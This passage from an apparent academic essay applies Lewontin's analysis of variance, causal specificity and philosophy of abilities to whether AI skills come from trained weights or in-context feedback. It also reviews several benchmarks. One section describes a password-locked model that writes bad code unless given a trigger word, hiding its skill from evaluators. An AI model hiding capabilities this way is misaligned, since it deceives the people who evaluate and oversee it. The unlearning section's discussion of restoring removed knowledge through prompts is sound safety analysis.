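Biologists had a similar argument about genes and environments. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for his partner to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to share out the credit. He thinks it equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

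The usual way around this is to ask about differences between individuals instead. Analysis of variance compares each score with the average and splits the deviation into parts. In our terms,

$$Y-\mu = (\bar Y_W-\mu) + (\bar Y_F-\mu) + I_{WF} + e$$

Here $Y$ is the score of one run, and $\mu$ is the average over all runs. $\bar Y_W$ is the average over runs with the same weights, and $\bar Y_F$ is the average over runs with the same feedback. $I_{WF}$ is what remains for a given combination of weights and feedback, and $e$ is noise. The variance of each part seems to show how much each factor matters.

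Lewontin objects that these averages depend on which individuals are in the sample. The invented scores show how much this matters. The table below gives the share of the variance due to each part when an experimenter assigns weights and feedback independently and mixes the four kinds of run in different proportions.

| Runs in the sample | Weights | Feedback | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have trained weights, half have feedback | 44% | 28% | 28% |
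| 90% have trained weights, half have feedback | 14% | 78% | 9% |
| Half have trained weights, 90% have feedback | 85% | 7% | 7% |
| All have trained weights, half have feedback | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half have trained weights, all have feedback | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The agent works the same way in every row, and only the sample changes.

The last two rows describe common situations. When many customers use copies of one frozen model, the copies share their weights, so apart from random sampling, any difference in the skills they acquire must come from their feedback. When a benchmark gives the same examples to several models, the differences must come from the models. A company studying its customers and a laboratory comparing models could therefore both calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same technology.

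Lewontin shows that holding a factor fixed can increase the variance, so a factor's share of the variance is not the amount that would disappear if we held that factor fixed. In the first row of the table, the total variance is 1,425. If we give feedback to every run, half the runs score 90 and half score 0, and the variance rises to 2,025. If we give feedback to none, it falls to 25.

For the same reason, giving the weights a large share of the credit doesn't show that better feedback would be useless. Lewontin makes this point about heritability, the share of a trait's variance that is associated with genetic differences. He was replying to claims, most prominently by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, that high heritability limits what schools can do for IQ. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Treatments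 for inherited metabolic disorders depend on this possibility. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) places the argument within Lewontin's long campaign against biological determinism.

### Norms of reaction

Lewontin says we should instead study the norm of reaction, which gives the trait that each genotype produces in each environment and can be graphed with one line per genotype. When biologists measured the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, a few genotypes did badly at all three, but many of the other lines crossed, so which genotype survived best depended on the temperature.

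A norm of reaction for learners would plot performance across a range of tasks or feedback, with one line for each set of trained weights. Some meta-learning experiments already provide one. Goddard and colleagues' transformers had nearly flat lines when trained on a wide region, but when trained on a narrow region, they performed worse outside it. The lines for Wang and colleagues' bandit agents crossed, so which agent did better depended on whether the arms were linked or independent. On a benchmark made up mostly of linked bandits, an analysis of variance would make one set of weights look simply better.

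Lewontin allows one exception. If the lines are parallel, the gap between any two learners is the same for all feedback, and the gap between two kinds of feedback is the same for all learners. The effects then add, and it doesn't matter which combinations are in the sample. But a small interaction in one sample doesn't show that the lines are parallel everywhere, because most benchmarks cover only a short stretch of the lines, where even lines that cross can look nearly parallel.

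Whether effects add can also depend on the units of the score. Suppose an agent scores 10 with neither factor, 20 with trained weights alone, 40 with feedback alone and 80 with both. The interaction is 30 points, but it disappears on a logarithmic scale because training always doubles the score and feedback always quadruples it.

Credit is also hard to divide when an agent acts, because its weights influence the feedback it receives. Lewontin gives a parallel from genetics. If employers discriminate by skin colour, genes that affect skin colour also affect income, and economic success appears heritable in the analysis. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, an agent that pulls the informative arm first gets better information than one that doesn't. An analysis of scores would credit the whole gain to the weights, although the gain comes through the feedback.

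Taylor (2006), in *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for failing to distinguish clearly between an effect and a measurable factor. Finding that some varieties of a crop outgrow others doesn't identify the genes responsible. Similarly, "which model" may account for most of the variance in benchmark scores, but that label covers the architecture, training tasks, network size and training length, and the analysis doesn't separate them.

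### When the parts really do add up

Some causes can still have shares. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends the everyday idea that one cause can contribute more than another, using the example of two factories that pollute the same river. If each factory discharges waste through its own pipe, we can measure both flows, so the factories are like the two bricklayers.

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) starts with a case from physics. If gravity and electricity both act on a particle, we can use classical physics to work out which contributes more to its acceleration. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, another gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. We can calculate this from the particle and its surroundings, without comparing it with a population of other particles.

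To divide credit for a skill in the same way, we would need one law that says how much skill a set of weights produces and another that does the same for the feedback. The closest thing to this is a Bayesian learner's belief about its task. On a scale of log-odds, belief is a sum:

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{left}\mid D)}{P(\text{right}\mid D)}=\log_2\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}+\sum_i\log_2\frac{P(d_i\mid \text{left})}{P(d_i\mid \text{right})}$$

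Suppose the prior odds are 19 to 1 against the left arm being the better one, and the better arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The prior contributes $\log_2(1/19)$, about −4.2 bits, and three rewards from the left arm contribute $3\log_2 3$, about +4.8 bits, so the learner now slightly favours the left arm. The weights and the feedback seem to make separate contributions, as the two forces do.

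The comparison fails when we change the outer training. If the good arm had given a reward 60% of the time in training and the bad one 40%, the same three rewards would contribute only about 1.8 bits, though the learner would still favour the right arm. The weights determine how much each reward counts. By contrast, changing the particle's mass doesn't change the electrical force on it. The log-odds therefore let us divide the credit for a belief only after we accept the learner's way of interpreting the evidence, which comes from the weights. Even then, they don't divide the credit for the score, which depends on which arm the learner pulls.

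The same gap exists in a network whose weights change on the new task. Its final weights are the starting weights plus the updates, but its skill is not the sum of their separate skills.

### Which skill, and whether there is one

Even if causes don't have shares of the credit, they may have different roles. When a dropped cigarette starts a forest fire, the fire also needs oxygen, but we usually blame the cigarette. John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific basis for separating an event's cause from its background conditions. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) tries to supply one, using the production of RNA in cells as an example.

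To make RNA, a cell needs both DNA and the enzyme that copies it, RNA polymerase. In a typical population of RNA molecules, the DNA sequences vary and the enzyme doesn't, so the differences between the molecules come from the DNA. Waters calls the DNA an "actual difference maker" and the enzyme only a potential one. DNA is also a highly specific cause, since it can vary in many fine steps and each change produces its own change in the RNA. The philosopher James Woodward developed the same notion of specificity using the example of a radio, where the on-off switch and the tuning dial both affect what we hear but the dial gives much finer control.

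This suggests that in meta-learning, the feedback determines which skill the agent acquires, while the weights determine whether it acquires one and how fast. In Dark Room, moving the goal changes the rewards, and therefore where the agent ends up going. Replacing the trained weights with random ones leaves the agent wandering.

Actual difference making doesn't settle much on its own because the result depends on the population, as in an analysis of variance. Only the feedback varies among copies of one model, and only the weights vary among models with the same feedback. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that researchers may have good reasons to concentrate on genes but denies that Waters has shown genes to be a different kind of cause.

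Specificity looks more promising because it can be measured. Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, calculates this for a radio with eight stations. If we set the on/off switch and the dial at random, the dial has 1.5 bits of specificity for what we hear and the switch has 1. With four stations, both have 1 bit, and with 32, the dial has 2.5.

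Calcott also analyses the radio by asking how one cause affects the other, instead of weighing them against each other. The dial has 3 bits of specificity when the radio is on and none when it is off, so the switch determines whether the dial controls anything. This is a better model for weights and feedback. In Dark Room, feedback can have up to 6.3 bits of specificity for the agent's destination when the weights are trained, and almost none when they are random.

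Weights can determine a network's destination as well as act as a switch. Suppose 81 networks ignore all feedback, and each always walks to its own square, with no two sharing a square. If we pick one of these networks at random, the weights have 6.3 bits of specificity for the destination and the feedback has none. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a cause's specificity isn't well defined until we choose probabilities for its possible states. So the weights determine only "whether" when we compare a trained network with a random one, but they can also determine "which" when we compare networks with different training. Bencomo and colleagues' network came close to this when it was given examples from a new divisor and produced curves like those from its training.

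### A learner that only selects

A learner whose weights store two complete skills, and whose feedback only selects between them, is a harder test for the proposed division of labour. The feedback fully determines which skill the learner shows, though it doesn't create either one. Under the proposal, this learner therefore gets the same verdict as an agent that works out a new skill from its experience.

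Embryologists faced this problem in the 1920s, when Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a salamander embryo, which then grew a second head. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells already had the capacity to build a head and that the cluster only released it, although it had first seemed to send instructions. Biologists call such a signal "permissive", as opposed to an "instructive" cause, which supplies the content.

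Calcott argues that a permissive cause has too few states to control everything that could happen, but still determines the outcome exactly, because background conditions have narrowed the possibilities. Explaining the outcome therefore requires looking at those conditions. To show that low specificity isn't what makes a cause permissive, he imagines a box in which a ball enters through one of two slots, bounces off pins and lands in one of four buckets. In one layout of the pins, each slot leads to a single bucket. In another, each slot leads at random to either of two buckets. The slot has one bit of specificity in both layouts, but it determines exactly where the ball lands only in the first, because there the pins have cut the possible buckets from four to two.

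This definition correctly classifies the feedback of the learner with two stored skills as permissive, since we have to look at the learner's weights to find out why those two skills were available. Oddly, it also classifies the feedback in Dark Room as permissive, even if the trained agent really does search for the goal. The feedback there selects one of 81 destinations, because the weights have already ruled out nearly all the possible action tables.

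We can separate these cases better by holding the weights fixed and making the feedback richer. In the regression experiments, feedback can have at most about 6 bits of specificity for where a learner with 64 stored tasks finally settles, however long the record. Ridge regression has no such limit. Whether feedback selects a skill or helps build it depends on how many different outcomes the feedback can produce with the weights unchanged. The difference is a matter of degree, because a store of a million skills allows finer control than a store of two.

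### Where the weights came from

One objection to crediting the weights is that the outer loop set them using feedback from earlier tasks, so their contribution really comes from old data. People also chose the tasks, the architecture and the loss. On this view, the credit belongs to the earlier tasks and the people who made these choices.

The history is correct, but the weights are still part of the explanation. Earlier data can affect what a frozen agent does on a new task only through its weights. If two training histories produced identical weights, the two agents would learn the new task in the same way. We can therefore study what the weights do without knowing how they were produced. The weights still cause the agent's behavior even though they have causes themselves. If credit always passed to earlier causes, the designers' credit would pass to their teachers, then to their teachers'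 teachers, and so on without end.

The weights depend on the architecture and the training method as well as the outer data. Gu and colleagues' two architectures became very different learners when trained on the same sequences, and Raventós and colleagues' transformer could learn a general procedure that its training loss didn't favour.

Old data and new data also contribute different things. When the new task is drawn independently from the task distribution, only the new data can identify it. But if the new task, or something very close to it, was in the training data, the old data may supply the content of the skill as well as the means of learning it. For example, a language model trained on the solution to a test problem may have the answer in its weights.

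The objection is right about some questions. Someone who wants to build a better learner has to change the outer tasks or the design, and someone who wants to know who is responsible for a harmful skill will look at the people who made those choices. How far back to trace the credit depends on what we want to explain or change. *Causal selection in context* (2025) argues that scientists' aims also depend partly on which causes their methods can reach. A researcher who can only edit prompts will tend to ask about feedback, while one who can retrain models will tend to ask about weights. So a survey of published explanations may reflect the available tools more than the relative importance of the causes.

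### The best case for each answer

The view that capability lies in the trained weights is strongest when learners get the same feedback but perform very differently. In McCoy and colleagues' language experiment, the meta-trained network was almost perfect after 100 examples, while the randomly initialized network still got most words wrong after the same 100. If everyone can easily get the examples, good weights are the scarce resource. The view is also right about any learner that only selects among stored skills. But the meta-trained network still needed examples from the new language, and the comparison can't show what those examples contributed because both networks had them.

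The argument for crediting feedback is that it supplies facts about the new task, such as where the goal is, which arm gives the most reward or how a particular language divides its words. When the task is drawn independently, frozen weights can't contain these facts. On some tasks it also makes little difference which competent learner receives the feedback. Duan and colleagues' trained agent, for example, barely beat a short hand-written rule on a five-armed bandit. But the learner does have to be competent, because a random network would have done no better than chance. Crediting feedback therefore works when good learners are plentiful enough to treat as a background condition, as we treat oxygen when explaining a forest fire.

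Nobody disputes that removing either weights or feedback usually ruins the skill, so the interaction answer is easy to defend in a weak form. The stronger form says that the lines in the norm of reaction aren't parallel. If weights and feedback made separate contributions that added up, the better of two learners would be better by the same amount on every task. The lines for Wang and colleagues' agents crossed, so no fixed division of credit between weights and feedback can fit the results. The stronger claim is much weaker for some learned optimizers. The learned rule Celo2 finished almost level with the hand-written Muon, so that comparison left hardly any difference between the learners for an interaction to explain.

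## Does being able to learn a skill count as having it?

Laskin and colleagues' distilled agent can't walk straight to the goal when it first enters a new Dark Room. A few episodes later it can, although its weights haven't changed. We could say that the agent acquired a skill, or that it had the skill from the start and only lacked some information. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does, so no experiment on it can decide between them. The disagreement is about what it means to have a capability, which philosophers were debating long before neural networks existed.

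### Three kinds of knower

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be "a knower". In the first, a man is a knower simply because he is human, and humans are the kind of being that can have knowledge. In the second, he has learned grammar and can use it at will unless something external prevents him. In the third, he is using it right now, for example to recognise a particular letter A.

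The untaught man and the trained grammarian are both only potential knowers, but the untaught man has to change under instruction, while the grammarian only has to start using what he has learned. Aristotle thinks that starting to use it hardly counts as a change. He says it would be absurd to describe a builder as altered whenever he builds a house.

Once the agent has found the goal, it resembles the grammarian. Before its first episode it seems closer to the untaught man, but Aristotle's test doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on whether the context is part of the learner. The agent's weights don't change as it learns, which suggests that it was a grammarian all along, but it can't go straight to the goal until its context changes.

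Modern philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player stands at the service line with a racquet and ball. She has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. If she were miles from any court, she would lack the specific ability but keep the general one.

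The agent in Dark Room learns where to go from its rewards. This makes the rewards different from a tennis racquet, which a player needs in order to serve but which doesn't teach her how. Someone who has never played still can't serve after we hand her a racquet. Comparing the rewards to missing equipment therefore doesn't support the claim that the agent already has a general ability to reach the goal.

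The encyclopedia also describes narrow abilities, which depend only on the agent's internal makeup, so exact duplicates must share them. Wide abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. Suppose we make two copies of the agent and give only one of them a record of the room in its context. Whether they have the same narrow abilities again depends on where the learner ends, because they do if the context counts as surroundings but not if it counts as part of the agent.

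### What would happen if the model tried?

On the conditional analysis, a traditional theory of ability, someone can do something if she would do it were she to try. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this to language models. They propose that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and count the wording of the prompt and the method of sampling answers among the background conditions.

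A model "tries" to add, in the sense used here, if adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. One test is to change the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when we ask for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while replacing "+" with "plus" should not. Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to answer 57 to every question. It still gets 23 + 34 right, but it gives the same answer for 24 + 34, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

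The account explains why a failure doesn't always show that a capability is missing. Safety training can make a model much less likely to attempt a harmful task without making its attempts less successful. Harding and Sharadin say the model keeps the capability in that case.

The role of feedback is harder to determine. On one account, worked examples in a prompt may partly serve to get the model to try the right task. If a model can already judge whether a film review is positive, a few labelled reviews may only show it that the user wants this judgement. A request to reason step by step instead raises the chance of success once the model is trying. Neither kind of prompt changes the weights, so on this account prompts reveal a capability rather than create one.

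In Dark Room, the agent is arguably trying to reach the goal from its first step, since it is already searching for it. It fails because it doesn't know where the goal is. The rewards provide that information, so they aren't part of the trying. It is unclear whether they are a background condition, like good lighting, or change what we are testing.

The account allows any way of building a prompt from a question, including adding a record of earlier episodes or the answer itself. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that contain the answer because a model that merely repeats it isn't trying to do the task. But in Dark Room, their test for trying doesn't clearly separate using a record from copying an answer. If we move the goal but leave the old record in the context, the agent should at first walk to the old square, much as a model that copies answers would repeat an old one. If we change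 the record along with the goal, the agent should walk to the new square. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on whether we treat the record as part of the task.

The simplest solution is to include the feedback in the description of the task. Before the agent enters the room, it already has the ability to "find the hidden goal within a few episodes and keep returning to it", but it can't "walk straight to the goal in the first episode" except by luck.

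### The argument that the skill was there all along

Someone might object that this gives the weights too little credit. The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. When a model learns in context, its weights don't change.
2. Frozen weights define a fixed function. Whatever that function would do with a given input is one of its dispositions, even if nobody ever supplies the input.
3. Such dispositions are capabilities.
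4. Therefore the model already has every skill that it could learn in context.

This argument applies equally to a learner that works out every solution from the evidence. It therefore differs from the weights answer, the view that outer training produced each behaviour ready-made.

The weights of distilled agents and prompted language models don't change as they learn a task, though those of a network that VeLO trains do. Fixed weights are weak evidence that a system already had a skill, because nearly every learner has some part that stays the same. A child's genome is essentially fixed while she learns Mandarin, but nobody concludes that the genome already contained the skill. A program that trains a neural network from scratch is fixed too. Together with the network's random starting weights, it is a function from training data to a finished model. If fixed functions already have whatever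 they can learn, then an untrained network and its training program already have every skill that training could produce.

A defender can reply that we have to draw the boundary somewhere, and that the weights are a sensible place. Harding and Sharadin give a reason for this, which is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations should count as part of the model. For them a fine-tuned model is therefore a new model, while a prompted one is not. But they also call the choice largely conventional. Write $f$ for the fixed function, $c$ for the context and $x$ for the current question:

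$$f_c(x) = f(c, x)$$

The function $f$ stays the same throughout, but $f_c$, the function that answers questions, differs for each context and improves when the model learns. Both descriptions are correct, but the one in terms of $f$ makes it sound as if nothing was acquired.

The usual counterexample is a newborn, who could learn Mandarin but doesn't speak it. A defender will say that the comparison fails because learning changes the child's brain. But suppose a child's synapses were frozen at birth, and she stored everything she learned in continuing electrical activity. She would still need years of listening and practice. It would be odd to say that she spoke Mandarin at birth just because she stored her lessons differently. The defender can insist that she did, and that ordinary language is misleading here because it developed around learners whose brains change. But then the defender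 is proposing a new use of the word "capability", and we can ask whether it is any better than the ordinary one.

It is hard to deny that a fixed function has a disposition to respond in a particular way to any input it can accept. It is less clear that an agent has such a disposition when it needs a million episodes to learn a skill. In Dark Room, a million episodes would be 20 million steps, far more than the distilled agent's context can hold. The agent's final behavior would depend on a long chain of its own actions and the room's responses, most of which would no longer be in its context. The disposition therefore belongs to the agent and the room together, and is a wide ability at best.

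The defender can accept this and describe the disposition as "would succeed after a million episodes in this room", but almost any program would succeed with that much experience. One example is a random search that tries a new random action table in every episode and remembers the best one so far. The hardest goals are in the corners, eight steps from the centre. A random table has a probability of $70/5^9$, or about 1 in 28,000, of following a shortest route to a given corner and staying there, so a million episodes would almost certainly be enough for any goal. If being able to learn a skill eventually counts as having it, random search has it too, and saying that a program has a skill no longer distinguishes good learners from bad ones.

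Most of the trouble comes from the premise that dispositions are capabilities. Glass is disposed to break, but we don't usually call that an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for agents and their actions, while Harding and Sharadin leave open whether models are agents. Even if we ignore the question of agency, the premise counts far too many things as capabilities.

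An interpreter is a program that runs any other program it receives. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can act as one. For every function that a computer can calculate, there is a prompt that makes this transformer calculate it. If being able to learn a skill counts as having it, this transformer already has every skill that any program could have.

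A defender may accept this result, since people do say that a laptop can play chess even before anyone installs a chess program. But in this sense the transformer has the same capabilities as all other universal computers, so listing them doesn't distinguish it from them. The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a transformer, or that anyone could find the right prompts. For chess, someone would have to write a chess program, which is most of the work of getting a computer to play.

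A prompt that contains a full solution raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If we paste a finished proof into the context and ask for a proof, a model can succeed by copying. Following instructions does take skill. A cook who needs a recipe can still cook, and a poor cook may ruin a good recipe. But if nearly everyone who can read could follow the recipe, success is weak evidence of the cook's skill. Saying that she can make the dish is misleading if we don't mention the recipe.

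The argument is strongest when a password unlocks the skill. Suppose a developer trains a model to write good code when the prompt contains a nonsense word, and bad code otherwise. An evaluator who doesn't know the word will see only bad code. It still seems right to say that the model can program, because it couldn't have learned to program from a nonsense word.

This case is convincing because the password contains nothing about the task. The developer could have chosen another word and unlocked exactly the same skill. The password's shortness isn't the reason, since the goal's location in Dark Room is also short, at 6.3 bits, but a different location sends the agent to a different square.

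The argument shows only that if a model would do a task after receiving certain feedback, it has the capability to do the task given that feedback. The model has this conditional capability before the feedback arrives, partly because of its weights. It doesn't follow that the model could already do the task without the feedback. The password case is persuasive because the missing input, the password, has nothing to do with how the task is done.

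### Working definitions of "latent"

Researchers who train language models face a practical version of this dispute when a model improves after further training. They want to know whether it gained a new skill or began to show one it already had. Two papers from 2026 offer definitions that can lead to different answers about the same model.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They compare the activity of a model that shows a skill with that of a version that doesn't, and summarise the difference as one direction for each layer. They then translate these directions to fit a second model and add them to its activity. This raised the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B on a set of mathematics problems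 from 8.0% to 20.1% without changing its weights. A version of that model with standard further training reached 18.2%, even with a prompt to reason step by step.

The skill was plausibly latent here, because the same directions apply to every problem and so can't contain the answers to individual ones. But the definition counts anything that a prompt can bring out as latent, which includes every skill that a model can learn in context. Read literally, it would make the route to an unknown goal latent in the distilled agent, and chess latent in the universal transformer.

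In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that trained the bandit agents) set a stricter standard. They define capability separately for each problem, by the probability $P$ that one attempt succeeds. If 128 attempts all fail, $P$ is probably below $3/128$, or about 0.023, and they count the model as incapable of solving the problem. They count it as capable if $P$ is at least 0.125, or one expected success in eight attempts. They class problems in between as transitional.

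They use this definition to argue that reinforcement learning can create capabilities even when it only strengthens existing skills. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, then

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7^5 \approx 0.168$$

Before training, the model falls below the lower threshold. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, the model passes the upper threshold. To test the idea, the researchers trained models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models' success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

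The result is useful whatever we call it, but the line between "incapable" and "capable" depends on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. The upper threshold is one divided by the number of attempts the evaluator allows. Allowing 500 attempts instead of eight would lower the threshold to 0.002, and the model would count as capable before any training.

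Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity. They note that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training, since the model fails in both cases. The difference may appear in how much it has to absorb from the training data. They measure this with prequential coding, the method of compressing a dataset with a learner that keeps updating. If $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average cost on new examples, the excess description length is

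$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 0.1 bits after ten examples, so its total loss above that final level is $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ bits. The second improves steadily over the whole run, and its total is about 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model seems to have already had the skill, while the second seems to have learned it during training.

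A small total doesn't prove that a skill was latent, because a task that takes only a few bits to specify will also give a small total, even if the model had no information about the answer beforehand. The total also depends on the training algorithm, as Donoway and colleagues make explicit. If the learning rate is too low, a model may be slow to show a skill it already had, which increases the total.

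### Naming the feedback along with the skill

All these definitions need some limit on the help a system may receive. We can state that limit instead of leaving it implicit in the word "capability". A full statement would give the skill, the level of performance, the kind and amount of feedback needed to reach that level, and who has to supply it.

| System and skill | What it needs first | Who has to supply it |
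|---|---|---|
| Password-locked model writing good code | The password | Anyone who knows the word, even a non-programmer |
| Distilled agent walking to a hidden goal | A few episodes of exploration | The agent and the room |
| Newborn speaking Mandarin | Years of conversation | People who speak Mandarin |
| Universal transformer playing chess | A complete chess program | Someone who can write one |
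| Model giving a proof by copying it | The proof | Someone who has already found it |
| Agent that learns very slowly | A million episodes | Someone who can afford to run them |

The last column often matters as much as the amount of feedback. A system that needs an expert's solution is useful only where an expert is available, but one that can gather its own evidence may succeed even where nobody knows the answer.

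*Abilities* similarly allows for degrees. The encyclopedia describes a tennis player who can serve only when there is hardly any wind and nothing distracts her. She has the ability to serve, but it is more "local" than that of a player who can serve in almost any conditions. Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, from educational psychology, is another precedent. It concerns how well a task's difficulty matches a learner's abilities. *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a model's zone as the questions on which demonstrations improve its performance. This separates questions the model answers unaided, questions it answers with demonstrations, and questions where demonstrations don't help.

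Someone who accepts the latency argument can still say that the graded statement was true of the weights all along. That is right, at least for a given environment and a fixed way of running the model, because the weights then determine how quickly and how far the system would improve. But describing how a system would improve doesn't imply that it has already improved, and the graded statement preserves that distinction.

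Evaluators could also describe the feedback in whatever way flatters their system. If they called a worked solution "a hint", a system that merely copied it would look like a quick learner. A graded statement depends on an accurate description of the help, so the evaluator has to publish what the system received. Fine-tuning can be graded in the same way. Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as a new one, but they suggest that the computation needed to bring out a capability could measure how hard it is to elicit.

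### Learning curves instead of single scores

If capability depends on feedback, a single score measures it at only one level of feedback. An evaluation should test a system with no feedback and then with increasing amounts. Several recent benchmarks do something like this.

*EvaLearn* (2025) has 648 problems arranged in 182 sequences of seven, each drawn from one type of task. In one condition, a model solves every problem separately. In another, it sees the earlier problems in the sequence, its own answers and detailed comments on them. The benchmark reports accuracy at each position in the sequence and measures how fast the model improves by the slope of a straight line fitted to those figures. The table shows overall accuracy for four of the nine models, which are all more than a year old.

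| Model | Each problem alone | With feedback on earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 46.4% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 54.3% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4% | 35.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than o3-mini without feedback but 18 points lower with it, so a conventional test, which gives no feedback, would have put DeepSeek-R1 ahead. Five of the nine models did better with feedback, one of them by only 0.1 points, and four did worse. The scores with feedback are averages over all seven positions in a sequence, including the first, where there is nothing to learn from yet, so they probably understate any gain by the end. A drop in score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned nothing or the longer prompt may have distracted it.

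The slope alone can't distinguish a model that gets everything right from the start from one that never gets anything right, because both have a slope of zero. It should therefore be reported with the starting score. A straight line can also hide uneven improvement. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) found that models improved with experience at test time, but not steadily.

*EdgeBench* (2026) tested five frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on tasks they could work on for up to 12 hours, submitting attempts along the way. The benchmark scores models at time budgets from 2 to 12 hours and counts how many submissions beat the model's previous best. Opus 4.8 finished first, although it submitted less often than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 had the highest proportion of submissions that beat its previous best but finished behind the top two models, so frequent improvement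 evidently doesn't guarantee the best final result.

A curve of the best result so far can never go down, and it will usually rise even if every attempt is independent of the others. To show that a model is learning, the curve has to beat one from repeated attempts without feedback. It should also beat one from attempts with false feedback, since Kwon and colleagues found that random rewards often helped as much as true ones.

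*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares the learning curves of people and AI agents on 20 games. It also measures how much of one episode's sequence of actions reappears in the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. The agents' greater repetition could help explain a flat learning curve, though the paper cautions that repeated actions don't necessarily mean a repeated strategy. Repetition can also be a good sign, as when the distilled agent in Dark Room repeats its route after finding the goal.

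*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures learning with a single score. Its environments come without stated rules or goals, so the player has to explore. The benchmark counts every action that a system takes to complete a level, including exploration. Each level's score is based on the square of the ratio of a human baseline to this total, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets about 25%. This penalises a system for needing more experience, which an ordinary success rate wouldn't do.

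The score still doesn't show where the efficiency came from. A system might need few actions because it learns quickly, or because its training had already covered similar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern about this approach, which goes back to Chollet's definition of intelligence. A benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of learning in general. The graded statement has the same limit, because a curve for one kind of task and one kind of feedback describes only how a system learns under those conditions.

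### Knowledge that returns through the context

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model's weights, which is called unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one never trained on the removed data. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even exact unlearning can't guarantee that a model won't use the knowledge, because a user can supply it again in the prompt.

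Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the point with a made-up scheme in which a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. If a user writes the definition of a tiger into the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again. They call this "ununlearning", and the term also covers knowledge the model never had. They support their case with this example and argument, not with an experiment.

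Describing a capability by how much help the model needs is more useful than counting every skill it can learn in context as already present. Before the concept of a tiger was removed, the model could reason about tigers without help, but now it needs a definition from someone who knows what a tiger is. If every skill it can learn in context counted as present, removing the concept would not have removed the capability, a model trained without any mention of tigers would also have it, and no unlearning method could remove anything that a prompt can explain.

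How much protection this provides depends on how hard the missing material is to find and supply. One sentence is enough to restore the tiger. Restoring a large body of specialist knowledge might take a long document that few people could write, and the model would have to be able to learn from it. Donoway and colleagues make a similar point about fine-tuning. People with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while one that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

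Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent certain uses also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to be imperfect as well. They also ask who is responsible when a user supplies a harmless-looking fact and the model combines it with knowledge the developer left in place to derive something forbidden. The developer could remove more of that knowledge, but a model that no longer knew what "striped" meant would also fail on zebras.
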